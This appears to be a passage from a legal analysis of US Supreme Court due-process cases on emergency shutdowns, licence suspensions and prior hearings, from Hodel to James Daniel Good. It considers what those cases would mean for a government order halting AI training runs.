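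- An inspector closed a Pittston Coal Company preparation plant because he thought that a dam holding coal slurry was an imminent hazard. Five hundred men were out of work for two days, until he came back and admitted that he had had no valid reason.
- The Black Creek Mining Company received a violation notice and a $1,400 penalty for piling rock on a ledge left by earlier mining. It had nowhere else to put the rock, so it stopped work. Five months later it won its appeal, but its creditors had repossessed its equipment and it had gone out of business.

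The Black Creek example is the saddest but the least relevant, because the company stopped under the threat of more penalties rather than because of a cessation order. A federal official also later disputed the judge's account. The Pittston example is awkward for both sides because the inspector was wrong, but a doubtful slurry dam is the kind of hazard Congress wanted inspectors to worry about after Buffalo Creek.

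Williams also mentioned a case of inaction. Black water from a deep mine had killed a great many fish in the Powell River, but inspectors who knew about it never ordered the mine to stop. The government's questions at trial suggested that they had held back because an order would have put 500 to 1,000 people out of work. Inspectors who can close a mine at once may be too cautious as well as too hasty, and requiring a hearing first would not make them less cautious.

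### Two hours' notice

A federal court in Washington had already upheld the same provisions in 1978, using the *Fuentes* conditions. Williams thought that court had considered the Act only as written. He conceded that the statutory definitions "appear to be well designed", but thought that in practice they left the decision to one inspector's judgment, and he did not trust inspectors to restrain themselves.

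He applied *Mathews* balancing instead. He reasoned that a small mine might not survive even a one-day halt, while the public had a strong interest in stopping real dangers. But he saw no reason the government could not put its case to a federal judge or an administrative law judge on two hours' notice. His own district had the heaviest weighted caseload per judge of any federal court, and it could still hear urgent matters within a few hours.

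So the district judge barred cessation orders without a prior hearing until Congress wrote more objective criteria. He held that even then the Secretary would have to answer a request for temporary relief within 24 hours, instead of five days, so that an operator who lost could go straight to court.

The two-hour hearing was the best idea in his opinion, because it would have taken so little of the government's time. Some rough figures show how its value depends on the danger. If the Paramount and Pittston orders were among the 35 that he had counted in 1979, about one order in nine was mistaken. If each mistake cost $175,000, Paramount's total loss, a hearing that caught every mistake would save about $19,000 per order. Suppose that a dam has one chance in 1,000 of failing during the two hours, and that the flood would kill as many people as the one at Buffalo Creek. Waiting would then cause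 0.12 deaths on average, which is far too many to accept for a saving of $19,000. But if the threat is mud in a stream, two hours will usually make little difference, and the hearing is worth holding.

Williams required a prior hearing in all of these cases, including that of the failing dam, which made his ruling easier to reverse.

### The Supreme Court's answers

The U.S. Supreme Court suspended the ruling while it considered the appeal and reversed it on 15 June 1981. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for eight justices. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result and wrote separately about Congress's power over commerce, so no justice dissented on due process.

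Marshall applied the emergency exception, citing the cases on poultry, vitamins, taxes, the savings association, wartime controls and the yacht. He called public health and safety a "paramount governmental interest" and found that cessation orders met a need for swift action. He cited neither *Fuentes* nor *Mathews* in this part of the opinion. After classifying the orders as emergency measures, he did not weigh the operators' losses against the harm a short delay could cause or discuss the two-hour hearing.

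On the inspectors' discretion, he wrote that the Act and the regulations were "specific enough to control governmental action" and, if anything, more specific than other standards that courts had upheld. One of those standards let officials take over a savings association whose management was "unsafe or unfit". Another, upheld by an appeals court, let aviation officials act in an "emergency requiring immediate action".

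That comparison is fair for danger to people but weaker for environmental harm, where the regulation covers any appreciable damage that nobody can repair immediately. Marshall quoted that definition in a footnote but did not defend it separately, and his argument about urgency mostly concerned health and safety. All three orders issued to Paramount were for environmental harm.

Marshall answered that the reversal of the mistaken orders showed that the review procedure worked. He reasoned that errors occur in any programme, and applied the test from *Yakus*, which was whether the procedure was "incapable of affording due process". He added in a footnote that a "pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" might make the case different, but that three overturned orders were far from enough to show one.

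This is a sound reason not to strike down a whole statute, but it is less reassuring to an operator, because Paramount won its appeal and still lost its coal. Marshall's count also leaves out the Pittston order, which no appeal overturned because the inspector withdrew it himself. Marshall did not say how many mistakes would amount to a pattern, or whether their number matters more than their proportion.

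Marshall restored the five-day limit mainly for lack of evidence against it. Five days was a maximum, and nobody had shown that the Secretary took that long, that the wait had harmed a particular operator, or that the Secretary could respond faster. Marshall called the later hearings "prompt and adequate" but did not say how long they could be delayed and still count as prompt.

The Court also declined to rule on the requirement that operators pay a proposed penalty into escrow before contesting it. Marshall found the challenge premature because none of the plaintiffs claimed to have received a penalty. Williams had calculated that penalties could reach $150,000 before any hearing. Federal courts in Indiana, Virginia and Iowa had all held the prepayment rule invalid in early 1980, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982).

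### How far the ruling reaches

*Hodel* was a challenge to the statute as written, so the Court did not decide whether any particular cessation order was lawful. An operator who thinks an inspector has misused the power can still challenge the order in court. In *Jaward Corp. v. Watt* (1983), as summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter, a federal court in western Virginia held that it could decide whether an order against one company violated due process. It gave temporary relief to certain small mines, but on the ground that the regulations behind the orders were probably invalid. An operator who is refused temporary relief can also go to a judge, and Williams heard such a case in *Patrick Coal Co. v. Office of Surface Min. Reclamation and Enforcement* (1987).

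The hazards in *Hodel* were physical, and inspectors could go and look at them. The "rational person" test is easier to apply to a cracked dam, because people can imagine whether they would stay below it during repairs. The test gives much less guidance where experts disagree about whether a danger exists, as they might over a training run. Inspectors can also misjudge hazards they can see, as the Pittston inspector did with a dam.

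The Court also relied on Congress's work on the issue. Committees had held hearings on surface mining since 1968, and President Ford had vetoed two earlier bills. The final Act defined the danger, reserved immediate orders for the worst cases and set deadlines for review. Marshall described the cessation orders as Congress's own compromise between the companies' wish to be heard and the public's safety. He also gave weight to the Secretary's regulations, so an agency may fill in some of the detail. But the decision gives little support to an agency that writes its own definition of an emergency under a vague statute.

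Officials have since used cessation orders where there may be no danger. The Office of Surface Mining's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation; Interim and Permanent Program Regulations* (1982), issued ten months after the decision, allowed the agency to order anyone mining without a valid permit to stop. A missing permit is as easy to verify as a missing milk certificate was in Milwaukee. That ease of verification is a good argument under *Mathews*, but Marshall's argument was different because it depended on the need to act before somebody got hurt.

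## Suspending a licence or an official before the hearing

In *Hodel*, Justice Marshall called the mine operators' later hearings prompt and adequate without saying how long officials could take. The Supreme Court has said more about timing, and about how sure officials must be before they act, in cases where the government suspended someone's licence or suspended someone from a job. These cases are closer to a training halt than most seizures are, because a suspended driver still owns his car but may not drive it, much as a halted developer would still own its computers but could not use them for training.

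### A driver with too many convictions

*Dixon v. Love*, a 1977 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a 25-year-old Chicago truck driver. Illinois suspended his licence in November 1969 for three traffic convictions within a year, and again in March 1970 after he drove while suspended. He then had a clean record until August 1974, when police twice arrested him for speeding. On 31 March 1975 a court convicted him of speeding for the third time in 12 months. In June he received notice that the state had revoked his licence.

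The statute let the Illinois Secretary of State, who is in charge of driving licences, revoke a licence without a prior hearing if a driver's convictions showed "disrespect for the traffic laws". The Secretary had adopted rules that turned most of these decisions into counting, even though people could disagree about what shows disrespect. Each offence carried points, and a driver suspended three times in 10 years lost his licence automatically. Love's third speeding conviction led to his third suspension.

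Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, applied *Mathews* balancing and upheld the revocation. A driver who later won could not recover the time he had spent off the road, but Blackmun thought a licence less vital than the payments that welfare recipients live on. The state also offered restricted permits for commercial drivers and for hardship. These permits were slower than the opinion implies. Love applied for a hardship permit on 10 June and got it on 25 July, and a truck driver can lose a good deal of income in 45 days. (He was not off the road in the meantime, because a judge had temporarily blocked the revocation.)

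The opinion's stronger argument is that a prior hearing would have done little to prevent mistakes. Love had already had the chance of a full court hearing on each charge, and he did not dispute any of the convictions. If a clerk had miscounted them, he could say so in a letter. At a prior hearing he could only ask the Secretary to be lenient and depart from his own rules. Blackmun said that this might make a driver feel he had received "more personal attention", but would not protect any legal right.

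The public interest was safety on the roads. That distinguished the case from *Bell v. Burson* (1971), where the Court had required a hearing before Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers to secure payment for accidents. Yet Illinois took 67 days after the last conviction to remove Love from the road, which was enough time to hold a hearing. As in the yacht case, the state moved slowly and then argued that it could not wait. The argument is more plausible for drivers as a group, because if demanding a hearing delayed revocation, every driver facing revocation would have a reason to demand one.

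Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Marshall, wrote separately to limit the decision. He said that the Court had approved a rule that left the official no judgment to make, and had not approved revoking a licence because an official privately concluded that somebody's record showed disrespect. On his reading, *Dixon* would give much more help to a government that halted training runs on an easily checked ground, such as the lack of a required certificate, than to one that halted them because an official had decided that a model looked dangerous.

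### A driver who refused a breath test

Two years later, in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the government had no earlier court judgment to rely on. Massachusetts imposed a 90-day licence suspension on any driver who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The arresting officer had to write a report of the refusal at once, under penalty of perjury, and have a witness and the police chief endorse it. When the report arrived, the Registrar of Motor Vehicles had to suspend the licence.

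Donald Montrym was in a collision in Acton on the evening of 15 May 1976. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that an officer found him "glassy eyed", unsteady and slurring his words, and arrested him at 8:30. At 8:45 he refused a breath test. Twenty minutes later, apparently after speaking to his lawyer, he changed his mind, but the police would not let him take it. A state court dismissed the drunk-driving charge on 2 June, apparently because of the police's refusal, but the Registrar of Motor Vehicles still suspended his licence five days later.

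Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a majority of five, said that when a prompt later hearing is available, the Court has generally required only that the earlier procedure provide "a reasonably reliable basis" for concluding that the facts are as a responsible official says. This standard is not high, and it is probably the clearest statement in the case law of how sure the government must be before it acts.

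Burger thought the sworn report met that standard. The officer had seen the refusal himself, was trained to observe, and could be sued for damages over an unlawful arrest or prosecuted for lying. Officials' personal liability had been a similar safeguard in the poultry case, though qualified immunity has since weakened it. A driver could also walk into one of the Registrar's offices, surrender his licence, and get a hearing immediately. Montrym instead went to a separate appeal board, which offered him a hearing date in July. He then sued.

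Justice Potter Stewart and three others dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mackey v. Montrym*. Stewart objected that the state suspended a driver's licence solely on a police officer's account of their encounter, and that the driver could give his own version only at a police station. The state also did not tell drivers they could have a same-day hearing.

Montrym's own case lends some support to Stewart's objection. Even an accurate report from the officer could leave open whether someone who changes his mind after 20 minutes has "refused" under the statute. Burger answered that the rules should suit the ordinary case. He also pointed out that Montrym's lawyer had told the Registrar about the dismissal but had not enclosed the court's order, which might have settled the matter.

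The safety argument is again weaker than it looks, since Massachusetts let Montrym keep his licence for 23 days after the arrest. Burger also argued, without relying on urgency, that if drivers could postpone a suspension by demanding a hearing, more of them would refuse the test and the state would lose its best evidence of drunkenness. A government might make a similar argument about a developer that refused to let inspectors test a model. Refusal is easier to prove than danger, so a statute that authorised a halt for refusing inspection would have a better chance of satisfying *Mackey*.

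### A police officer charged with a felony

In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the ground for the suspension came from outside the employing agency. Richard Homar was a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, a state institution in Pennsylvania. On 26 August 1992 the state police arrested him during a drug raid at a friend's house and charged him with a felony. The university immediately suspended him without pay.

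The Supreme Court held unanimously that the university did not have to hear him before suspending him. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that an early hearing would mainly establish whether there were reasonable grounds for the suspension, and the arrest and charge had already shown that there were. Independent officers had made the arrest, so the university was not relying on its own suspicions. The university also had a strong interest in not leaving an accused felon in a position of great public trust. It could have suspended him with pay, but Scalia did not think the Constitution required taxpayers to fund his leave.

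The prosecutor dropped the charges on 1 September. The university kept Homar suspended while it investigated, and did not let him give his side until 18 September. The lower courts had not considered whether he was heard promptly enough, so the justices sent that question back to them. An arrest can therefore justify a suspension on the first day without justifying it three weeks later, especially once the charges have been dropped.

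Each state had a substitute for a prior hearing. Illinois relied on earlier trials, Massachusetts on a sworn eyewitness and a same-day hearing, and the university on another agency's decision to bring charges. These substitutes made it unlikely that officials had acted on a whim or a rumour. The Court accepted that as enough for a temporary measure, even though none of them proved that the person was dangerous.

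### A horse called Be Alert

Reliable grounds for a suspension are not enough if the hearing comes too late. The leading case is *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), about a harness racehorse trainer in New York.

On 22 June 1976 Be Alert, a horse trained by John Barchi, finished second at Monticello Raceway. Two days later a state racing board official told Barchi that a urine test had found a drug in the horse. Barchi said he was innocent. According to the trial court's account in *Barchi v. Sarafan*, he took a lie-detector test on 28 June and another the next day at the board's request, and both supported him. The board did not give him access to the specimen or the analysis. On 8 July the official suspended his licence for 15 days, starting on 10 July.

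New York's rules made a trainer responsible for guarding his horses. If a horse tested positive, the board presumed that the trainer had either drugged it or carelessly let someone else do so. He could rebut the presumption at a hearing, but the statute set no date for one. After the hearing, the board had up to 30 days to decide, and the suspension stayed in force throughout. So a trainer could serve his full 15-day suspension and then wait at least another 15 days for a ruling. Barchi skipped the hearing and went to federal court.

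Justice Byron White, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, first found that Barchi had a protected interest in his licence, because the board could not withdraw it at will. Under state law, the board had to establish both the drugging and some fault by the trainer, even if only carelessness, before suspending him.

He then held that New York could act before a full hearing. It had an important interest in honest racing, and it needed only probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that the trainer was at fault. The testing official's assertion, "although untested and not beyond error", was enough at this stage to show the drugging, and the presumption was enough to show the trainer's fault. The lie-detector results did not change this, since the trainer might have been careless even if he knew nothing about the drug.

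This part of the decision could help a government that relied on technical evidence, because an expert who had tested a model by a prescribed method might support a temporary halt before anyone cross-examined her. But the racing board was looking for a substance that was either in the urine or not. A test of what a model might do after further training would leave much more to the expert's judgment.

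Barchi also had some opportunity to respond. The board told him about the result 16 days before the suspension began, and he gave its investigators his side more than once. The case is therefore weak authority for an order issued without warning.

### Why New York lost

White nevertheless agreed with the trial court that the suspension was unconstitutional. He wrote that a trainer with a short suspension was "as likely as not" to serve all of it before the state had to prove anything. Barchi might have done nothing wrong, and the horse might not have been drugged. A ruling in his favour after the 15 days could clear his name, but he would already have lost the work.

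The state gave no reason for the delay, and White saw no good one. New York had as much interest as Barchi in finding out quickly whether he was honest. It had acted first to protect racing while the facts were uncertain, and prolonging the uncertainty did not serve that purpose. The hearing therefore had to begin and end "without appreciable delay".

White did not turn this phrase into a number of days. A hearing after 40 days might be soon enough for someone suspended for a year, but it would be useless to someone suspended for 15 days. Short training halts raise the same problem. If the hearing on a 10-day halt takes place on day 20, the developer has served the whole halt without a chance to contest it, even though a government might think that a short halt needs less procedure because it does less harm.

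The trial court had also objected that thoroughbred trainers could postpone a suspension during an appeal while harness trainers could not. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the legislature could reasonably have thought that harness racing needed stricter control. An industry will therefore find it hard to win a challenge only by showing that a similar industry faces looser rules.

### The indicted bank president

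Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a much longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises some banks.

Congress had given federal bank regulators the power in 1966 to suspend bank officials charged with crimes of dishonesty. The statute did not provide for a hearing before or after the suspension. In *Feinberg v. FDIC* (1976), a federal court accepted the lack of a prior hearing but said that a suspended official must get a prompt one afterwards. Congress responded in 1978 by adding a standard and a timetable. A regulator could suspend an indicted official if his continued service might threaten depositors' interests or public confidence in the bank. The official then had these rights:

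1. He had 30 days after receiving the suspension to ask for a hearing.
2. The agency had to hold it within 30 days of his request.
3. The agency had to give its decision within 60 days of the hearing, with reasons if it ruled against him.

The longest wait from request to decision was therefore 90 days, unless the official asked for more time.

Mallen was president and a director of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa. On 10 December 1986 a federal grand jury charged him with making false statements to the FDIC and his bank. The FDIC suspended him on 20 January 1987, and the order reached him six days later. On 30 January his lawyer asked for a hearing by 9 February. The agency set one for 18 February, 19 days after the request.

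The hearing never took place, because Mallen sued on 6 February and a federal judge blocked the suspension the day before it was due. The judge thought the statute allowed too much delay and should have guaranteed a right to present witnesses. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously.

Stevens, who wrote the opinion, readily accepted the timing of the suspension. Mallen did not claim a right to be heard before it. Congress had found that quick suspensions might be necessary to protect depositors and keep the public's confidence, and the indictment gave "substantial assurance" that this one had a basis. In the vitamin case, Justice Douglas had compared an agency's own finding of probable cause with a grand jury's. In Mallen's case an actual grand jury had made the finding, and Stevens emphasized its independence.

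### Three considerations for judging delay

Stevens wrote that a court should not judge a delay "in a vacuum". It should examine:

- the importance of the private interest and the harm that the delay does to it;
- the government's justification for the delay, and how it relates to the interest behind the original action;
- the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken.

These resemble the *Mathews* factors, but they apply to the wait after the government has acted.

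In weighing the private interest, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that losing one's livelihood is serious. But the indictment had already damaged Mallen's reputation, and Justice Stevens thought the suspension would add little to that damage. He also suggested that a suspended official would not want the agency to decide with "excessive haste", because an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place. This is a strange interest to attribute to Mallen, who had asked for a hearing within 10 days.

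The agency had a more convincing justification for delay than New York did. It had to predict how depositors and the public would react, perhaps from a large body of evidence, and a rushed decision could restore a dishonest banker and create the danger that the suspension was meant to prevent. New York had given no reason to think that the facts about Be Alert would take long to establish.

Stevens thought the low risk of error was perhaps the most important consideration. A grand jury had found probable cause, and the indictment would worry depositors whether or not Mallen was guilty. The statute allowed a suspension if he might threaten public confidence, as an indicted banker usually does. If the suspension had depended only on his guilt, it might well have been a mistake. Suspensions under this statute are rarely wrong, partly because Congress set a standard that is so easy to meet.

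The trial judge had noticed that Mallen's criminal trial would probably end before the FDIC ruled, and had compared his position with Barchi's. The judge reasoned that the FDIC's hearing was "a toothless remedy" if the agency could wait out the trial. Stevens replied that the trial gave Mallen another chance to end the suspension, because an acquittal would lift it, though a conviction would strengthen the case for it. The jury convicted him. Barchi had no other proceeding that could end his suspension.

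The statute let the agency decide whether to hear witnesses. An FDIC lawyer had said they were unnecessary, but the hearing officer never got to rule on the question. Stevens assumed that live testimony might be essential in some cases, and held only that the Constitution does not guarantee it in every case.

Stevens said that a 90-day wait would not *always* violate due process, which leaves room to challenge one in a particular case. A developer whose training run had only three weeks left could argue that the wait would destroy what it was trying to protect. If the agency had relied on its own staff, the developer could also point out that no independent body had found probable cause. The government would have to answer that it needed the 90 days to assess the danger.

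### Cash, towed cars and seized cars

The Court has allowed even longer waits when the government seizes property for forfeiture, that is, to keep it because of its connection with an offence. In *United States v. $8,850* (1983), customs officers at Los Angeles airport took that sum from a traveller who had not declared it, and the government waited 18 months to file its forfeiture suit. The Court borrowed a test from the law on speedy criminal trials and considered the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner had pressed for a hearing, and whether the delay had damaged her defence. It found the wait reasonable, mainly because the government was considering her request to return the money and prosecuting her during that time.

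*City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), the case of the towed car and the 27-day wait, involved a much smaller loss. The owner already had his car back, so he was deprived only of the money he had paid to get it back. The appeals court had wanted a hearing within days. The Supreme Court thought this would burden the city for little benefit, since the evidence about a parking sign would not change much in a month. That result is sensible for a small sum of money, but it offers little guidance for a loss that grows every day.

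In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), Alabama police seized two cars after finding drugs on the drivers. The owners had lent the cars out and said they knew nothing about the drugs. The state filed forfeiture suits 10 and 13 days after the seizures. Both owners got their cars back after more than a year.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, refused the car owners an early hearing and held that due process requires only a timely forfeiture hearing. He relied on two earlier decisions, including *$8,850*, and noted that the owners had waited a long time before asking the state courts to rule in their favour. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that police departments often keep the proceeds of forfeitures and so have a reason to seize cars on weak evidence.

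*Culley* concerned property that the government wanted to keep for good. It did not overrule *Barchi* or *Mallen*, which are closer to a case where officials stop an activity for a limited time. But a government lawyer could cite it to argue that courts may be reluctant to require an earlier hearing if the main one is reasonably prompt.

### A hearing that cannot change the result

A quick hearing is of little use if the official holding it cannot decide anything that matters. New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission suspended a driver's licence when it learned that police had arrested him for any felony or for certain lesser crimes. The driver could then ask for a hearing on whether he would endanger the public if he kept working.

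Suspended drivers challenged this procedure in *Nnebe v. Daus*. In 2011 the federal appeals court in New York held that the city did not have to hold a hearing before suspending them, because it had a strong interest in passengers' safety and an arrest was a reasonably reliable ground for suspension. But the court could not tell what issue the later hearing addressed, so it sent the case back for a trial on that question.

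The evidence showed that the hearing officers looked only at the crime charged. They assumed that the driver had committed it and asked whether someone who had done so would be dangerous. A driver could not win by showing that his own conduct or record suggested no danger. In 2019 the appeals court held that this violated due process. The driver had to have a real chance to argue that he in particular was not a threat, though the commission did not have to hold a trial on guilt.

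This is not easy to reconcile with *Dixon*, where Love could not have changed the result either. The best explanation is that the legal standards differed. Illinois's rules made the number of suspensions decisive, and courts had already tried the charges behind them. New York City claimed to be deciding whether a driver was dangerous, but it treated an untested arrest as settling the question. *Feinberg* had drawn the same distinction in 1976, suggesting that an automatic suspension on indictment might not need a hearing, whereas an official with discretion must listen to arguments about how to use it.

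The wording of the law behind a training halt could therefore determine what the later hearing must cover. If the law allowed a halt because a particular model was dangerous, the hearing would have to let the developer dispute the danger. If the law banned all runs above a certain amount of computing power, the developer might be able to dispute only whether its run had exceeded that amount.

### The federal rule on licences

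The Administrative Procedure Act adds some protection beyond the constitutional minimum. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), before a federal agency begins proceedings to suspend, revoke or withdraw a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action and a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. A business that has made an honest mistake therefore has a chance to correct it before losing its licence.

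The Act defines a licence broadly, to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and other forms of permission. The definition does not cover activities that require no permission, so the rule would apply to a training halt only if the developer held some form of federal permission for the run. The rule also does not bind state agencies, such as the ones that suspended Barchi and Love.

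The agency can skip the warning if the holder acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The second exception clearly covers danger to the public, but the word "interest" could cover much more. If any public interest were enough, agencies would rarely have to give a warning, because they nearly always have some public reason for suspending a licence. The word "requires" is a better guide, since it suggests that the agency must explain why a warning would not be enough.

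The exception in section 558(c) removes only the duty to warn and to allow time for compliance. The agency still needs a statute that lets it suspend the licence, and it must still provide any hearing the Constitution requires. A developer whose permission was suspended overnight for safety reasons might therefore have no claim under section 558(c), but it could still win under *Barchi* if the agency delayed the hearing.

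### The cases compared

| Case | Ground | Length of deprivation | Time to the later hearing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dixon* (1977) | Repeated traffic convictions | Indefinite revocation | State had 20 days from a request to schedule it, with no fixed date for holding it | Upheld |
| *Mackey* (1979) | Refusal of a breath test | 90 days | Available immediately | Upheld, 5–4 |
| *Barchi* (1979) | Drug found in a racehorse | 15 days | No limit, then up to 30 days for a decision | Acting first allowed, but later hearing not prompt enough |
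| *$8,850* (1983) | Undeclared cash | Until the forfeiture case ended | About 550 days before the government sued | Delay upheld |
| *Mallen* (1988) | Indictment for false statements | Until the charge was resolved or the agency ended the suspension | Set for 19 days after the request; at most 90 days to a decision | Upheld |
| *Homar* (1997) | Arrest and felony charge | About four weeks without pay | 23 days after the suspension | Acting first allowed; promptness left to the lower courts |
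| *David* (2003) | Illegally parked car | $134.50, until the hearing | 27 days | Upheld |
| *Culley* (2024) | Drugs found on drivers of borrowed cars | More than a year | Forfeiture suits filed after 10 and 13 days | No separate early hearing required |
| *Nnebe* (2011 and 2019) | Arrest of a taxi driver | Usually until the charge was resolved | Soon after a request | Acting first allowed, but later hearing inadequate |

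## Cases in which the Supreme Court required the hearing first

In the suspension cases, courts let officials act before a full hearing and argued mainly about what had to happen afterward. But *Goldberg*, *Fuentes* and several other Supreme Court cases between 1969 and 1993 required the hearing first. Some of the procedures the Court rejected served no urgent public need. Others left out the one question that mattered, or skipped a conversation that would have been almost no burden. The latest case, about a house in Hawaii, added the argument that officials could have protected the public with a milder step until the hearing.

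### Frozen wages and a lien on a house

In the Supreme Court case *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp. of Bay View* (1969), a finance company claimed that Christine Sniadach owed it $420 on a promissory note. Wisconsin let creditors garnish wages before trial. The creditor's lawyer got a summons from a court clerk and served it on the debtor's employer, which then had to withhold part of the debtor's wages until the lawsuit ended. Sniadach was 23 and earned $65 a week, according to *high court asked to review garnishment procedures of merchants and finance cos*, a press release from her lawyers at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. Her employer had $63.18 of her wages and withheld half, $31.59.

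Justice William O. Douglas, who had upheld the vitamin seizures 19 years earlier, wrote the opinion striking down the procedure. He accepted that summary action may satisfy due process in "extraordinary situations", and cited the vitamin case as an example. But Sniadach lived in the community, so a court could easily hear a suit against her, nothing in the facts called for special protection of the creditor, and Wisconsin had not limited garnishment to unusual cases.

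Douglas also worried that the later hearing might never take place. A debtor who needs her wages may pay the creditor's collection fees, or sign a new payment plan that includes them, just to get the money released. He had given much less weight to similar pressure on the vitamin company.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, concurring, defined Sniadach's loss more exactly as the use of her money between the freeze and the end of the suit. He considered this enough to require a hearing on whether the debt was at least probably valid. Justice Hugo Black answered in dissent that a year's interest on the frozen wages would come to about $3, and that she had never denied owing the debt. The interest is a poor measure of what half a week's pay is worth to someone living on it. Her failure to deny the debt is a more serious objection, but the Court rejected a similar one in *Fuentes*.

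*Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) involved a milder deprivation and an even weaker reason for haste. John DiGiovanni, who was suing Brian Doehr for assault and battery, asked a Connecticut court for a $75,000 attachment on Doehr's home, a lien to secure any damages he might win. The Supreme Court describes his supporting affidavit as five one-sentence paragraphs. State law let a judge approve the lien without notifying the owner, even if there was no emergency and the plaintiff posted no bond.

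In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Connecticut violated due process by letting a judge attach Doehr's house without a prior hearing, based on an affidavit from DiGiovanni, who was suing him for assault. Doehr could still live in the house, but the attachment restricted what he could do with it, and DiGiovanni had no interest in it before he sued. In *Mitchell*, by contrast, the store already had a lien and the dispute depended mostly on documents. Doehr's dispute was about a fight, and a judge who had read only DiGiovanni's account had little chance of spotting a mistake in it.

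*Coffin Brothers* is harder to distinguish, because the Court there allowed liens on bank shareholders' property before any hearing. But the money was for depositors, and the amount each shareholder owed was based on the number of shares they held. DiGiovanni's claim benefited only him and depended on a disputed event.

### A hearing on the wrong question

Paul Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed damages. Bell had no insurance. Under Georgia law, an uninsured driver involved in an accident lost his licence and vehicle registration unless he deposited security for the full amount claimed against him.

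Georgia offered a hearing before the suspension, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. Burson* (1971) explains that the hearing excluded any consideration of fault, so Bell could not argue that the girl had ridden into him. The Court unanimously struck down the procedure, according to *The Supreme Court of the United States, 1970-1971*, a review of that term's cases.

Georgia's own scheme made fault relevant. The state wanted security for damages that a driver might have to pay, and a driver who was not at fault would have nothing to pay. So before suspending Bell's license, the state had to consider whether there was a reasonable possibility of a judgment against him, though it did not have to hold the damages trial early. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, accepted that Georgia could have required every driver to have insurance, in which case fault would have been irrelevant.

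In *Nnebe*, the appeals court found that New York City's taxi commission had later made much the same mistake, though the commission held its hearing after the suspension. In both cases officials listened to the driver but would not consider the argument most likely to help him.

### A short exchange before acting

James Loudermill got no hearing before he lost his job. According to the ACLU of Ohio's case summary, *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill 470 U.S. 532 (1983)*, the Cleveland school board hired him as a security guard in 1979. He had written on his application that he had never been convicted of a felony. In 1980 the board discovered a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without asking him about it. Ohio law gave him a review only after the dismissal. Education Week (1985) reported that 19 other states had similar laws.

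Loudermill's conviction was easy to verify, but the records could not settle whether he had lied, since he later said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour. A short conversation might at least have raised that question.

Justice White wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a public employee who can be dismissed only for cause must have notice and an opportunity to respond before being dismissed. The Court called this initial hearing "an initial check against mistaken decisions". The hearing need only establish whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the charges, because the full hearing comes later. White suggested that if keeping an employee at work seemed dangerous, the employer could suspend him with pay while it heard his side.

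The Court was less demanding about the review after the dismissal. It rejected Loudermill's separate complaint that this review had taken too long, partly because the delay came from the thoroughness of the procedure. A slow full hearing is easier to defend when the person has already had a chance to respond, even a limited one.

*Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987) applied similar reasoning to a company. Federal law barred companies from firing truck drivers for complaining about safety. If the Department of Labor found reasonable cause to believe a company had done so, it could order the company to reinstate the driver before a full hearing. Roadway said it had fired its driver for misconduct. The department told Roadway about the driver's accusation and let it reply, but did not disclose the substance of the evidence supporting him.

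Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for a plurality, thought this inadequate. Roadway should have been told the substance of the evidence and given a chance to answer it in writing, meet the investigator and offer statements from its own witnesses. It had no right to cross-examine the department's witnesses before the temporary order, partly because a wrongly dismissed driver would go without wages in the meantime. A developer could use *Brock* to argue that officials must show it the results of their safety tests, not just tell it that a model is dangerous.

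### The house in Hawaii

*United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993) began with a police search of Good's home on 31 January 1985. Officers found about 89 pounds of marijuana. About six months later, Good pleaded guilty to a state drug offence. The state court sentenced him to a year in jail and five years' probation, fined him $1,000 and made him forfeit $3,187 in cash.

Four and a half years after the search, the federal government sued to take the house and the four acres around it. Federal law allowed the forfeiture of land used to commit or facilitate a serious drug crime. The case then moved quickly:

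1. On 8 August 1989 the government filed its suit.
2. On 18 August a magistrate judge, hearing only the government, found probable cause and issued a warrant. The government's affidavit described the conviction and what the police had found in 1985.
3. On 21 August the government seized the property without telling Good first.

Good was renting the house out for $900 a month. The government let his tenants stay, but told them to pay the rent to the United States Marshal.

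The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Good should have had notice and a hearing before the seizure. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, first rejected the government's argument that a warrant was enough. The government had taken control of the property itself rather than seizing it to preserve evidence, so it had to satisfy the Due Process Clause as well as the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures.

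Applying *Mathews* balancing, he found that the owner had a great deal at stake. The seizure took away Good's rights to sell the property, occupy it and collect rent, and a hearing might not come for many months. The risk of error was also too high. Congress had protected owners who did not know about or consent to the crime, but the magistrate judge had to ask only whether someone had used the property for drugs. An innocent owner could therefore lose control of a house before anyone considered his defence, a problem close to the one in *Bell*.

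### Why land differs from a yacht

The government relied on *Calero-Toledo*, the case of the leased yacht. Kennedy answered that the yacht might have disappeared if its users had been warned, and that the court needed the yacht within its reach to have power over the case. Neither problem arises with land, he wrote, because "real property cannot abscond" and a court can establish its authority by having a notice posted on the property and a copy of the papers left with the occupant.

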